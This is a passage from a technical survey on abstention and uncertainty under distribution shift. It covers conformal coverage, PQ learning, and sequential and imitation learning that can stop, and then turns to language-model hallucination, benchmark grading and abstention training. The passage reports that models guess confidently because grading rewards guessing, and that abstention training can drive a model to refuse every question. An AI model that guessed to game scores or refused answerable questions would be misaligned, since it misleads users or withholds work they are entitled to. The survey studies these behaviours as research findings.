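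Coverage can be low in a subgroup even when the overall figure looks acceptable. Under mild shift, most methods' coverage was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in their worst subgroup than on average. For the concrete, yacht hull and ship turbine data, Lawal and colleagues grouped inputs by distance along the shifted variable, so low coverage in one group can mean that the intervals fail where the model is furthest from its training data. The difference was about 4 points for the two methods whose intervals respond to the shift, weighted conformal prediction and the conformal Gaussian process.

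The street sensor shows the same problem over time. On held-out hours from before December, the four methods that Lawal and colleagues followed month by month had coverage of 93–97%. From December to March, coverage was 69–74% for the Gaussian process and 86–93% for the conformal quantile trees. Coverage did not decline slowly during the autumn, which left no early warning. At most 1.6% of the later readings lay outside the training range on any single input, so a simple range check would have flagged few of them.

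Coverage was 95% for nine months and 72% for the next four. The average of 88% makes the sensor look slightly imperfect, when in fact it stopped being reliable in December. Lawal and colleagues recommend comparing new errors with those from validation as soon as a few labelled measurements arrive. The typical error on this dataset doubled under the shift, so a few reference readings in early December might have been enough to reveal the problem.

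## What abstention can guarantee when the inputs change arbitrarily

The guarantees for confidence thresholds and prediction intervals assume that new data resemble the calibration data or differ from them in a known way. Theorists have also studied which guarantees are possible when the new inputs can be anything, including inputs that an adversary picked to cause errors. They usually assume only that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, which makes this covariate shift with no limit on its severity.

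A learner that must always answer can guarantee nothing when the inputs change arbitrarily. Two rules may agree on every training example and disagree everywhere else, so the training data cannot determine which is correct. If the learner adopts the wrong one, it will be wrong on every new input. Guessing at random between two labels would still be wrong half the time.

Knowing that the true rule is simple doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs. Suppose a machine fails above some unknown temperature. In tests it ran normally at 20, 35 and 60 degrees and failed at 80, 90 and 110. Any threshold between 60 and 80 fits these results. If every new case is at 70 degrees, a learner that cannot abstain could be wrong every time.

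A learner that may abstain can avoid this. All the thresholds that fit the data give the same answer at 60 degrees or below and at 80 or above. If the learner answers only in those ranges, it never makes a mistake, whatever temperatures occur in use. It also rarely abstains on familiar data. Suppose it has n training temperatures and gets one more from the same source. It abstains only if the new one is the highest safe temperature or the lowest failing temperature of all n + 1. Each of the n + 1 temperatures is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of abstaining is at most 2/(n + 1), or 2% with 99 training examples.

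The learner answers correctly at 500 degrees, but only because the true rule is a threshold. If the machine also failed below freezing, the learner would still predict that it runs normally at −10 degrees.

### Why the learner needs to see the new inputs

Abstaining wherever the consistent rules disagree works badly for slightly richer rules. Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously within one unknown range of speeds, and every speed tested so far was safe. The dangerous range could lie in any gap between tested speeds, so the consistent rules disagree about every untested speed. The learner would abstain on all of them, even those from the same source as the training data.

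*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) solves this by showing the learner the unlabeled new inputs before it decides where to abstain. Here the learner can abstain in every gap that contains more than k new speeds and answer "safe" elsewhere. The dangerous range fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes. With 10,000 tested speeds, 1,000 new ones and k = 10, it abstains in at most 90 of the 10,001 gaps, so it still answers most familiar inputs.

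Examining the new inputs together is useful because a cluster of them can be suspicious even when each one looks normal by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. An adversary can also find one input that the model gets wrong and submit it repeatedly. A confidence score fixed before the new inputs arrive can't detect the repetition.

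### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their setting PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It must keep two quantities small for every possible P and Q:

- the probability that it answers an input from Q and the answer is wrong
- the probability that it abstains on an input from P

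The first quantity is a share of all new cases, not just the answered ones, so the guarantee provides little information about how reliable individual answers are when the learner abstains on most cases.

The true rule must come from a known class with a limited VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. An algorithm called Rejectron then works as follows:

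1. It finds a rule h that fits all the training examples.
2. It searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs.
3. It abstains wherever the two rules disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such rule exists.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search ends, h answers at most a share ε of the new inputs incorrectly. Otherwise the true rule, which also fits the training data, would have qualified in step 2. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, and the limited VC dimension makes it unlikely to abstain on many other inputs from the same source.

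With n training examples, n unlabelled inputs, VC dimension d and a probability δ that the guarantee fails, the abstention rate on familiar data is at most ε* and the error on new data is at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For d = 10 and δ = 1%, ε* is about 10% with 100,000 examples and 1.2% with 10 million. It shrinks roughly like √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. Without a shift, a good learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, so halving it takes only about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every class, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

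They tested a simplified version on images of handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lowercase letters and a second model to tell the training images from the test images, and the system abstained on images that clearly looked like test images. Half the images in one test set were capitals, and half in the other were near-copies of letters the classifier had got wrong. With a suitable threshold, the system had a low error rate on both test sets and rarely abstained on familiar letters. SelectiveNet, the jointly trained network described earlier, handled the capitals well but failed on the near-copies.

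PQ learning limits the abstention rate on new data only to the rate on familiar data plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The five extrapolation datasets in the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues had no overlap under hard shift, so a PQ learner could abstain on every case there and still meet its guarantee. That would be no better than the method that abstained on 85% of hard-shift cases.

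The guarantee also weakens when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that both quantities stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron repeatedly has to find the rule with the fewest errors on a set of examples, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner reject an entire test set. The learner must accept with high probability when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, and whenever it accepts, its error on the test distribution must be at most ε.

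One of their tests extends the temperature example to halfspaces, which are rules that divide the space of inputs with a flat boundary. The learner uses the training data to locate the boundary very precisely, then counts the test inputs on which the remaining candidate boundaries give different labels. It accepts if there are few. In the temperature example, this would mean accepting when few new temperatures lie between 60 and 80 degrees.

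Another test compares moments, which are averages of products of input values, such as x₁²x₂. If the test inputs' moments differ noticeably from those of the training distribution, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the answer. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. Two polynomials that are close on the training distribution are therefore also close on the test distribution.

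These algorithms need a well-behaved training distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction, but they assume nothing about the test inputs. Even with such a training distribution, they are slow for some classes. Convex regions in d dimensions take roughly 2^√d steps to learn without a shift, but at least about 2^d steps with this guarantee, ignoring constants in the exponents.

A learner only has to accept when the training and test distributions are identical, so it may reject a whole test set because of a slight and harmless difference. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, when nothing is known about the training distribution, rejecting individual inputs, which seems much more precise, is about as hard computationally as deciding whether to reject the whole test set.

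The proof converts a learner that rejects whole sets into one that rejects single inputs. If the original learner accepts, the new one answers every input. If it rejects, it must have detected some difference between the training and test inputs. The proof uses this weak signal to divide the inputs into regions, and repeats the process within them. In the end, the original learner accepts each region, or the region contains almost only test inputs or almost only training inputs. The new learner abstains in regions of test inputs. In regions of training inputs it can give any answer, because few test inputs fall there.

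The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training distribution, even halfspaces are at least as hard to learn in this setting as a class of logical formulas whose learnability is a long-standing open problem. Klivans, Patel and colleagues showed that a learner can still learn halfspaces efficiently, and abstain on individual inputs, if it may request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

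When no rule is perfect, the guarantees depend on λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that any one rule in the class achieves. Earlier guarantees allowed a test error of λ plus the lowest training error in the class. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) lowers this to λ plus a small ε. If there is no shift and the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, λ is 10%, so the bound falls from 15% to just over 10%.

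The improvement comes from a different acceptance condition, which requires that, for every rule in the class, the learner's rate of disagreement with the rule on the test inputs be at most the rule's training error plus ε. Checking this condition needs no test labels. The learner can be wrong on a test input only if the rule that achieves λ is also wrong or the two disagree, so the learner's test error is at most the sum of that rule's test error, that rule's training error and ε.

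However, nobody can estimate λ without test labels. If the correct answers have changed so much that no rule fits both sets of data, λ is large and the guarantee is too weak to be useful, but the learner may still accept.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A system often has to respond to each input as it arrives. For example, a processor can save time by guessing which branch of a program will run next, or it can wait until it knows. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting for such tasks. Inputs come from a fixed "clean" distribution, but an adversary may insert any number of others. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct answer, but never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

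Yu and Blanchard (2026) point out in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that without abstention, no learner can learn even a threshold between 0 and 1 if an adversary chooses every input. The adversary can always present the midpoint of the range that still contains the threshold. Each answer halves the range but never reduces it to a single point, so the next input is as hard as the last.

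*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an abstaining learner that tracks a measure of how much the remaining rules can still disagree. For each new input, the learner calculates what this measure would become under each possible label. If both values are above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the higher value. If the prediction is wrong, the measure falls to the lower value, so each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter.

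If the learner knows the clean distribution, the measure starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, where β is a setting that the designer chooses, and never falls below 1. After M mistakes, (3/4)^M × (1 + β)^d must therefore still be at least 1, which gives

M ≤ d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

Over T rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β. With d = 10 and T = β = 1,000,000, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts.

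The task is much harder if the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, as would be normal in practice. The table shows how the bounds grow, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. The last two rows assume an adversary who fixes the inserted inputs in advance and a learner that balances the two kinds of error.

| Clean distribution | Result | Mistakes | Abstentions on clean inputs |
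|---|---|---|---|
| Known | *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* | d² log T | d |
| Known | Blanchard and colleagues | d log T | 2 |
| Unknown | Yu and Blanchard, February 2026 | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4) |
| Unknown | Blanchard and colleagues, November 2026 | √(dT) | √(dT) |

A designer can also trade mistakes against abstentions. The February result allows up to T^(3α) mistakes with about T^(1−α) abstentions, and the November result lowers the limit on mistakes to T^α. Ignoring constants and d, over a million rounds with about 10,000 abstentions, the February bound allows a mistake on every round, while the November bound allows about 100.

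Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no learner can do substantially better for every class of a given VC dimension. In their argument, the inputs come in blocks, each containing new inputs that earlier answers don't help to label. Only one block is clean, and the learner can't tell which. Answering therefore risks mistakes in every block, while abstaining to avoid them means abstaining in the clean block too.

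The November rates hold even if the learner receives the correct answer only when it makes a prediction. This matters because a system that abstains may never receive the answer. When the clean distribution is unknown and the adversary reacts to the learner's behaviour, guarantees are known only for some classes, including linear classifiers. It remains open whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable in that case.

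### Policies that stop when the environment changes

A robot's actions affect what it encounters next, so one bad action can lead to a series of unfamiliar situations. In imitation learning, a model learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) from an expert's demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to policies that may face different dynamics in use than in training, such as a driving policy trained on dry roads and then used on ice.

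The learner gets an expert's demonstrations from the training environment, including the actions, but from the new environment it gets only the states the same expert visited. For a driverless car, these could be dashcam videos from another city that don't record the steering. The learned policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new one it should perform almost as well as the expert until it stops. A policy that can't stop has no such guarantee, because the demonstrations may not determine what the expert would do in the new states.

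The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks a base policy and a small set of other policies, called "validators", that all fit the demonstrations. The base policy acts until any validator would choose a different action, and then it stops. The risk is that the base policy departs from the unknown expert before any validator's action differs from its own.

A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw K validators and one stand-in for the expert at random from the same pool. On any run, each of the K + 1 policies has the same chance of being the first to disagree with the base policy, so the stand-in is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1), or 5% for 19 validators. A theorem from game theory then implies that some way of drawing validators achieves the same bound, averaged over the recorded runs, for every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert.

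In Goel and colleagues' bound, the number of demonstrations needed to run Rejectron separately at each of H steps grows with H². SeqRejectron avoids this factor when the policy uses the same parameters at every step and the total cost of a run is limited. For stochastic policies, SeqRejectron adds up small differences between the policy and the validators and stops when the total passes a threshold, but the guarantees then require more data.

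If cost is measured only until the policy stops, a self-driving car could give up control when a crash is already unavoidable and still score well. Goel and colleagues therefore also bound the total cost when the expert takes over at the stopping point and finishes the run. This bound covers harm that the learner's actions cause after the handover, but it assumes an expert who is ready to take over at once.

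They tried the method on LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing simulation. The training environment had no wind, while the new one had a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. Each of the 20 trials used 30 demonstrations and 30 recordings without actions. As they raised the threshold for stopping, handovers to the expert quickly fell to almost zero in the training environment but declined much more slowly in the wind, so with a suitable threshold the policy handed over often in the wind and seldom without it. The experiment supports the general idea more than the theorem, because the researchers chose three validators with a faster approximate method.

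### From simple rules to neural networks

These guarantees are hard to apply to large networks. A network's VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters. For a VC dimension of one million, which would be small for a modern network, the PQ bound requires more than 80 billion labelled examples to bring ε* down to 5%. The actual error may be far lower than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Computation is another obstacle. Blanchard and colleagues note that calculating their measure of ambiguity would typically take time exponential in the VC dimension.

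A learner can also safely answer few unfamiliar inputs when the class of possible rules is flexible. Many networks can fit the same training data and still give different outputs on almost any unfamiliar input, so a learner that answers only when all of them agree might abstain on nearly all such inputs. A designer can avoid this by assuming a narrower class of rules, but the guarantee fails if the true rule lies outside it.

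Deep ensembles resemble a practical version of the same idea, since they compare a few models that all fit the training data. But Rejectron searches for the rule that disagrees most on the actual new inputs, while an ensemble's members differ only through chance variations in training, so they can all agree and be wrong. Training extra members to disagree on unlabelled new data might help, but it would not restore the guarantee unless the search covered every rule in the class.

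No amount of searching would help if the correct answers for the same inputs change, as they did for the street sensor in winter. A method that uses only unlabelled readings can't detect such a change if the readings look the same.

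## How language models behave on questions they cannot answer

Distance from the training data is a poor guide to where a language model will fail. The training text covers much of the public web, developers rarely publish it, and a question the model can't answer often looks just like one it can. For example, a question about Einstein's birthday differs from one about an obscure chemist's only in the name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists distribution shift as only one of several causes of error.

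Researchers create situations in which a good answer is impossible or unlikely. They ask for facts that the model probably never learned, pose questions that have no answer, remove part of the evidence, or make the task longer. Then they check whether the model declines to answer, or at least becomes less confident.

### How pretraining produces confident errors

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 when Kalai's birthday was and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

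They trace such errors to pretraining, and argue that generating valid text is harder than recognising it. Suppose we mix true statements from the training data with an equal number of random false ones. We then use the model as a classifier, by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If this classifier is wrong at a rate err_c, the share of falsehoods in the model's own output satisfies

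err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a calibration error, the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities is enough to reduce its loss. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large, so pretraining would not produce it.

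For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This bound builds on Alan Turing's insight that the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, roughly 20% of birthday questions will be about people the model has never seen, whose birthdays it can only guess. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this bound by about 2 percentage points, so a calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

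Some hallucinations have causes other than missing facts. Book and article titles usually appear many times in the training data, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells out the word and counts correctly.

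### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they can end up selecting for guessing.

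Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

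o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also makes almost four times as many errors because it abstains less often. Telling GPT-5-mini to guess added answers to about 62% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 6 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly.

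One proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. For example, a question might include the rule that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. Stating the rule lets one model do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, the best answer rate depends on a penalty that the model has to infer.

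In February 2026 they tested four frontier models on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check. In the check, the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree. These shares follow from the published scores and may be off by a point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
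| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, but 45% of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the score of all four models at every penalty.

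The models also remained overconfident when told how errors would be penalized. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Newer figures are second-hand, from the website Live in the Future, which lists results on the knowledge benchmark AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. This rate is 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all since superseded. At its listed accuracy of 57%, GPT-5.5 would be wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstain on no more than 6%. Models of similar general ability can evidently differ a lot in how often they decline to answer.

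### Is the grading really to blame?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. Models are about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different.

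*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations for hallucination besides grading. The first is a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The second is that training on human ratings rewards answers people like, and people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain. This doesn't contradict the proof. A program can be of little use and still never hallucinate if it answers only from a calculator and a list of known answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else.

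The incentive also seems weaker than the argument suggests, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA and scored lower than its predecessor. Kalai and colleagues concede that their remedy is limited because real users rarely state how confident an answer should be. A model that abstains well under a stated rule may not do so in ordinary conversation.

### Questions that have no answer

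Some questions leave out information needed to answer them. For example, a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks a language model how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The model has to detect that the weight is missing, and more knowledge would not help it answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack key details or rest on a false premise, and others concern unsolved problems, matters of opinion or recent events. For mathematics and science, it took ordinary exam questions and deleted everything before the final question. It measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Pointing out the missing detail counted as abstaining.

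Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference to recall. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar averages. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining, and on questions about events after the training data ended, they abstained less.

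Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models had 24% lower recall on average than the ordinary models they were built from, where recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines to answer. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed flat or fell.

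One likely cause is that reasoning training usually rewards a model for solving problems that have a checkable answer, so the model has little opportunity to learn that some problems have none. Across checkpoints from one model's training, abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, then got worse when training on checkable answers began.

The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. If so, the models have some of the information they need to abstain but have not learned to act on it. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many needless refusals, which is consistent with this explanation.

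The results show that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better abstention. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the results don't show how often current models abstain. The automatic judge also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

### Removing part of the evidence

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first showing it up to 18 frames of each video and then only 6. With fewer frames, the model's average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. Confidence computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the five options rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

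The model's stated confidence fell by about 3 percentage points while its error rate rose by about 4, from 23.6% to 27.4%, so confidence and accuracy agreed fairly well. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track the available evidence, but many questions need only a few frames. A fixed confidence threshold of 0.71 also worked as intended, with the answer rate dropping from 64% to 54% and the risk staying at 9%.

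In Ortiz's main example, the model saw 18 frames of two dogs playing and answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00. With 6 frames, it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70, just low enough for the threshold to block the answer.

Ortiz's stronger evidence comes from showing the model only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, while the confidence computed from the option probabilities fell by only 1 point. With 300 questions, the difference between these drops is suggestive at best. A better test would remove the frames each question depends on, so that accuracy would fall to chance and any remaining confidence would be unjustified.

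### Filtering answers or training a model to abstain

A designer can let the model answer every question and then withhold answers with low confidence scores, as in selective prediction, or train the model to say "I don't know". *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at equal answer rates.

At a fixed answer rate, training can lower risk by making the answers better or by choosing better which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. If the original model has an error rate r₀ and the new system answers a share c of the questions, its risk is

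r = r₀/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) × D

A is the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For example, a model might get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 300 questions, 240 of which it originally got wrong, so D is 80%. Training also corrects a net 35 of the other 700 answers, so A is 5%. The trained model makes 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 errors in 700 answers, a risk of 18%. A filter that also withheld 240 wrong answers out of 300 but left the rest unchanged would have a risk of 23%.

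Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that trains a model with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a set reward for abstaining. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Averaged over the nine combinations, D was 84.3% for TruthRL. For filters applied to the untrained model, it depended on the confidence score:

- 59.5% for the average log-probability of the words in the answer
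- 74.8% when the model judged whether its own answer was true
- 84.6% for semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups

With a good confidence score, a model without abstention training chose which answers to withhold as well as a model trained to abstain. TruthRL's remaining advantage was better answers, with an average A of 5.1%.

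One suggestion is to train the model only for accuracy and filter its answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues filtered them with a probe trained on the model's internal features. R-Tuning teaches a model to add whether it is sure of its answer, and UCPO adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table compares average risk at the answer rate of each abstention-trained model.

| Abstention training | Its own risk | Filter on the untrained model | Accuracy training, then filter |
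|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three versions | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The combination lowered risk by 8.1, 1.5 and 9.4 percentage points. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than filtering the untrained model. The gain over TruthRL is less certain because it comes entirely from one reasoning model, where the difference was 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

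Accuracy training sometimes damaged the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1. The probe held up better because the researchers refitted it after training. However, they fitted it on labelled questions from the same dataset as the test, so the results don't show how well it would work on a new kind of question. The results also don't cover larger models or longer tasks.

### Why trained models get stuck at one answer rate

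Designers can change a filter's threshold at any time, but a model trained to abstain has a single answer rate. In principle, they could set that rate through the reward used in training. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining r, then answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Raising r from −0.9 to 0 should therefore raise this threshold from 5% to 50%.

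In practice the reward for abstaining worked more like a switch. When abstaining scored −1, the same as an error, Zhang and colleagues' models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 the answer rate dropped abruptly. Further increases made little difference, and across rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 the answer rate varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. A filter added to such a model can only lower the answer rate further, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

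Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, which also complicates the advice to penalise errors. Under a penalty, a perfectly rational test-taker would answer only when its chance of being right was above the break-even accuracy. But training changes a model in small steps, and they prove that these steps can lead it to refuse every question.

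Suppose the model answers with probability p. The reward's effect on the model's tendency to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Developers usually add a second training term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but its effect is scaled by the same factor. If answering everything loses points on average, p falls, both effects weaken, and the model stays close to total refusal. Its average reward rises towards zero as p falls, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

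The collapse also requires that questions share parts of the mechanism that decides whether to answer, because otherwise the hard questions could not make the model answer fewer of the easy ones. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training made the model stop answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps.

The reward becomes even less effective under a common training method that samples several responses to the same question and rates each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. In a group with four abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer is rated −2 whether an error costs 1 point or 4.5. Because the size of the penalty has no effect, the model learns to answer when its confidence is above 50% instead of the intended 82%.

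The same arithmetic may explain the abrupt change that Zhang and colleagues saw. In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward of −0.9 for abstaining has exactly the same effect as a reward of 0.5, while a reward of −1 has no effect. The TruthRL versions in their main comparison did not collapse completely, though, and still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

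*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite, that tuning the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. The problem may therefore depend on the task and the training method. Che and colleagues' solution is similar to the filter. The model always answers and reports its confidence, training rewards accurate confidence, and the system applies a threshold only when the model is in use.

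### Success against task length

A model can fail at a long task even when it could do each part of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the human time (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes, and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took over about four hours. The best model succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, a length that had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

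Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested a simple reading of these curves. If every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, a constant hazard, the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With h at 8 hours, the model would succeed on 25% of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of up to 2.6 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to 7 minutes. A model that can often do a day's work may thus be unfit for much shorter jobs that need high reliability.

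The fit is only approximate. Under a constant hazard, the 80% length should be about a third of the 50% length, but METR found it to be about a fifth. Tasks of the same length probably differ in difficulty, which would widen the gap between the two lengths. Either way, the average success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, but each attempt succeeds or fails outright, and METR's curves don't measure whether the model gives any warning when it fails.

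In 2025 researchers disputed whether reasoning models fail suddenly, rather than gradually, beyond some level of complexity. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested these models on puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit.

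Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the largest Hanoi puzzles required longer answers than the models could output, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a short program to generate the moves, the models could write one.

A constant error rate per move can also look like a collapse in this test. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. Length can't be the whole explanation, because one model solved Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves but failed river crossing puzzles that take 11.

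*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests and found that each side was partly right. Models still had trouble at about 8 disks even when allowed to work in small steps, but they easily solved large river-crossing puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones. Counting every unsolved puzzle as a failure penalises a model for correctly declining an impossible one.

### Agents that check their own work

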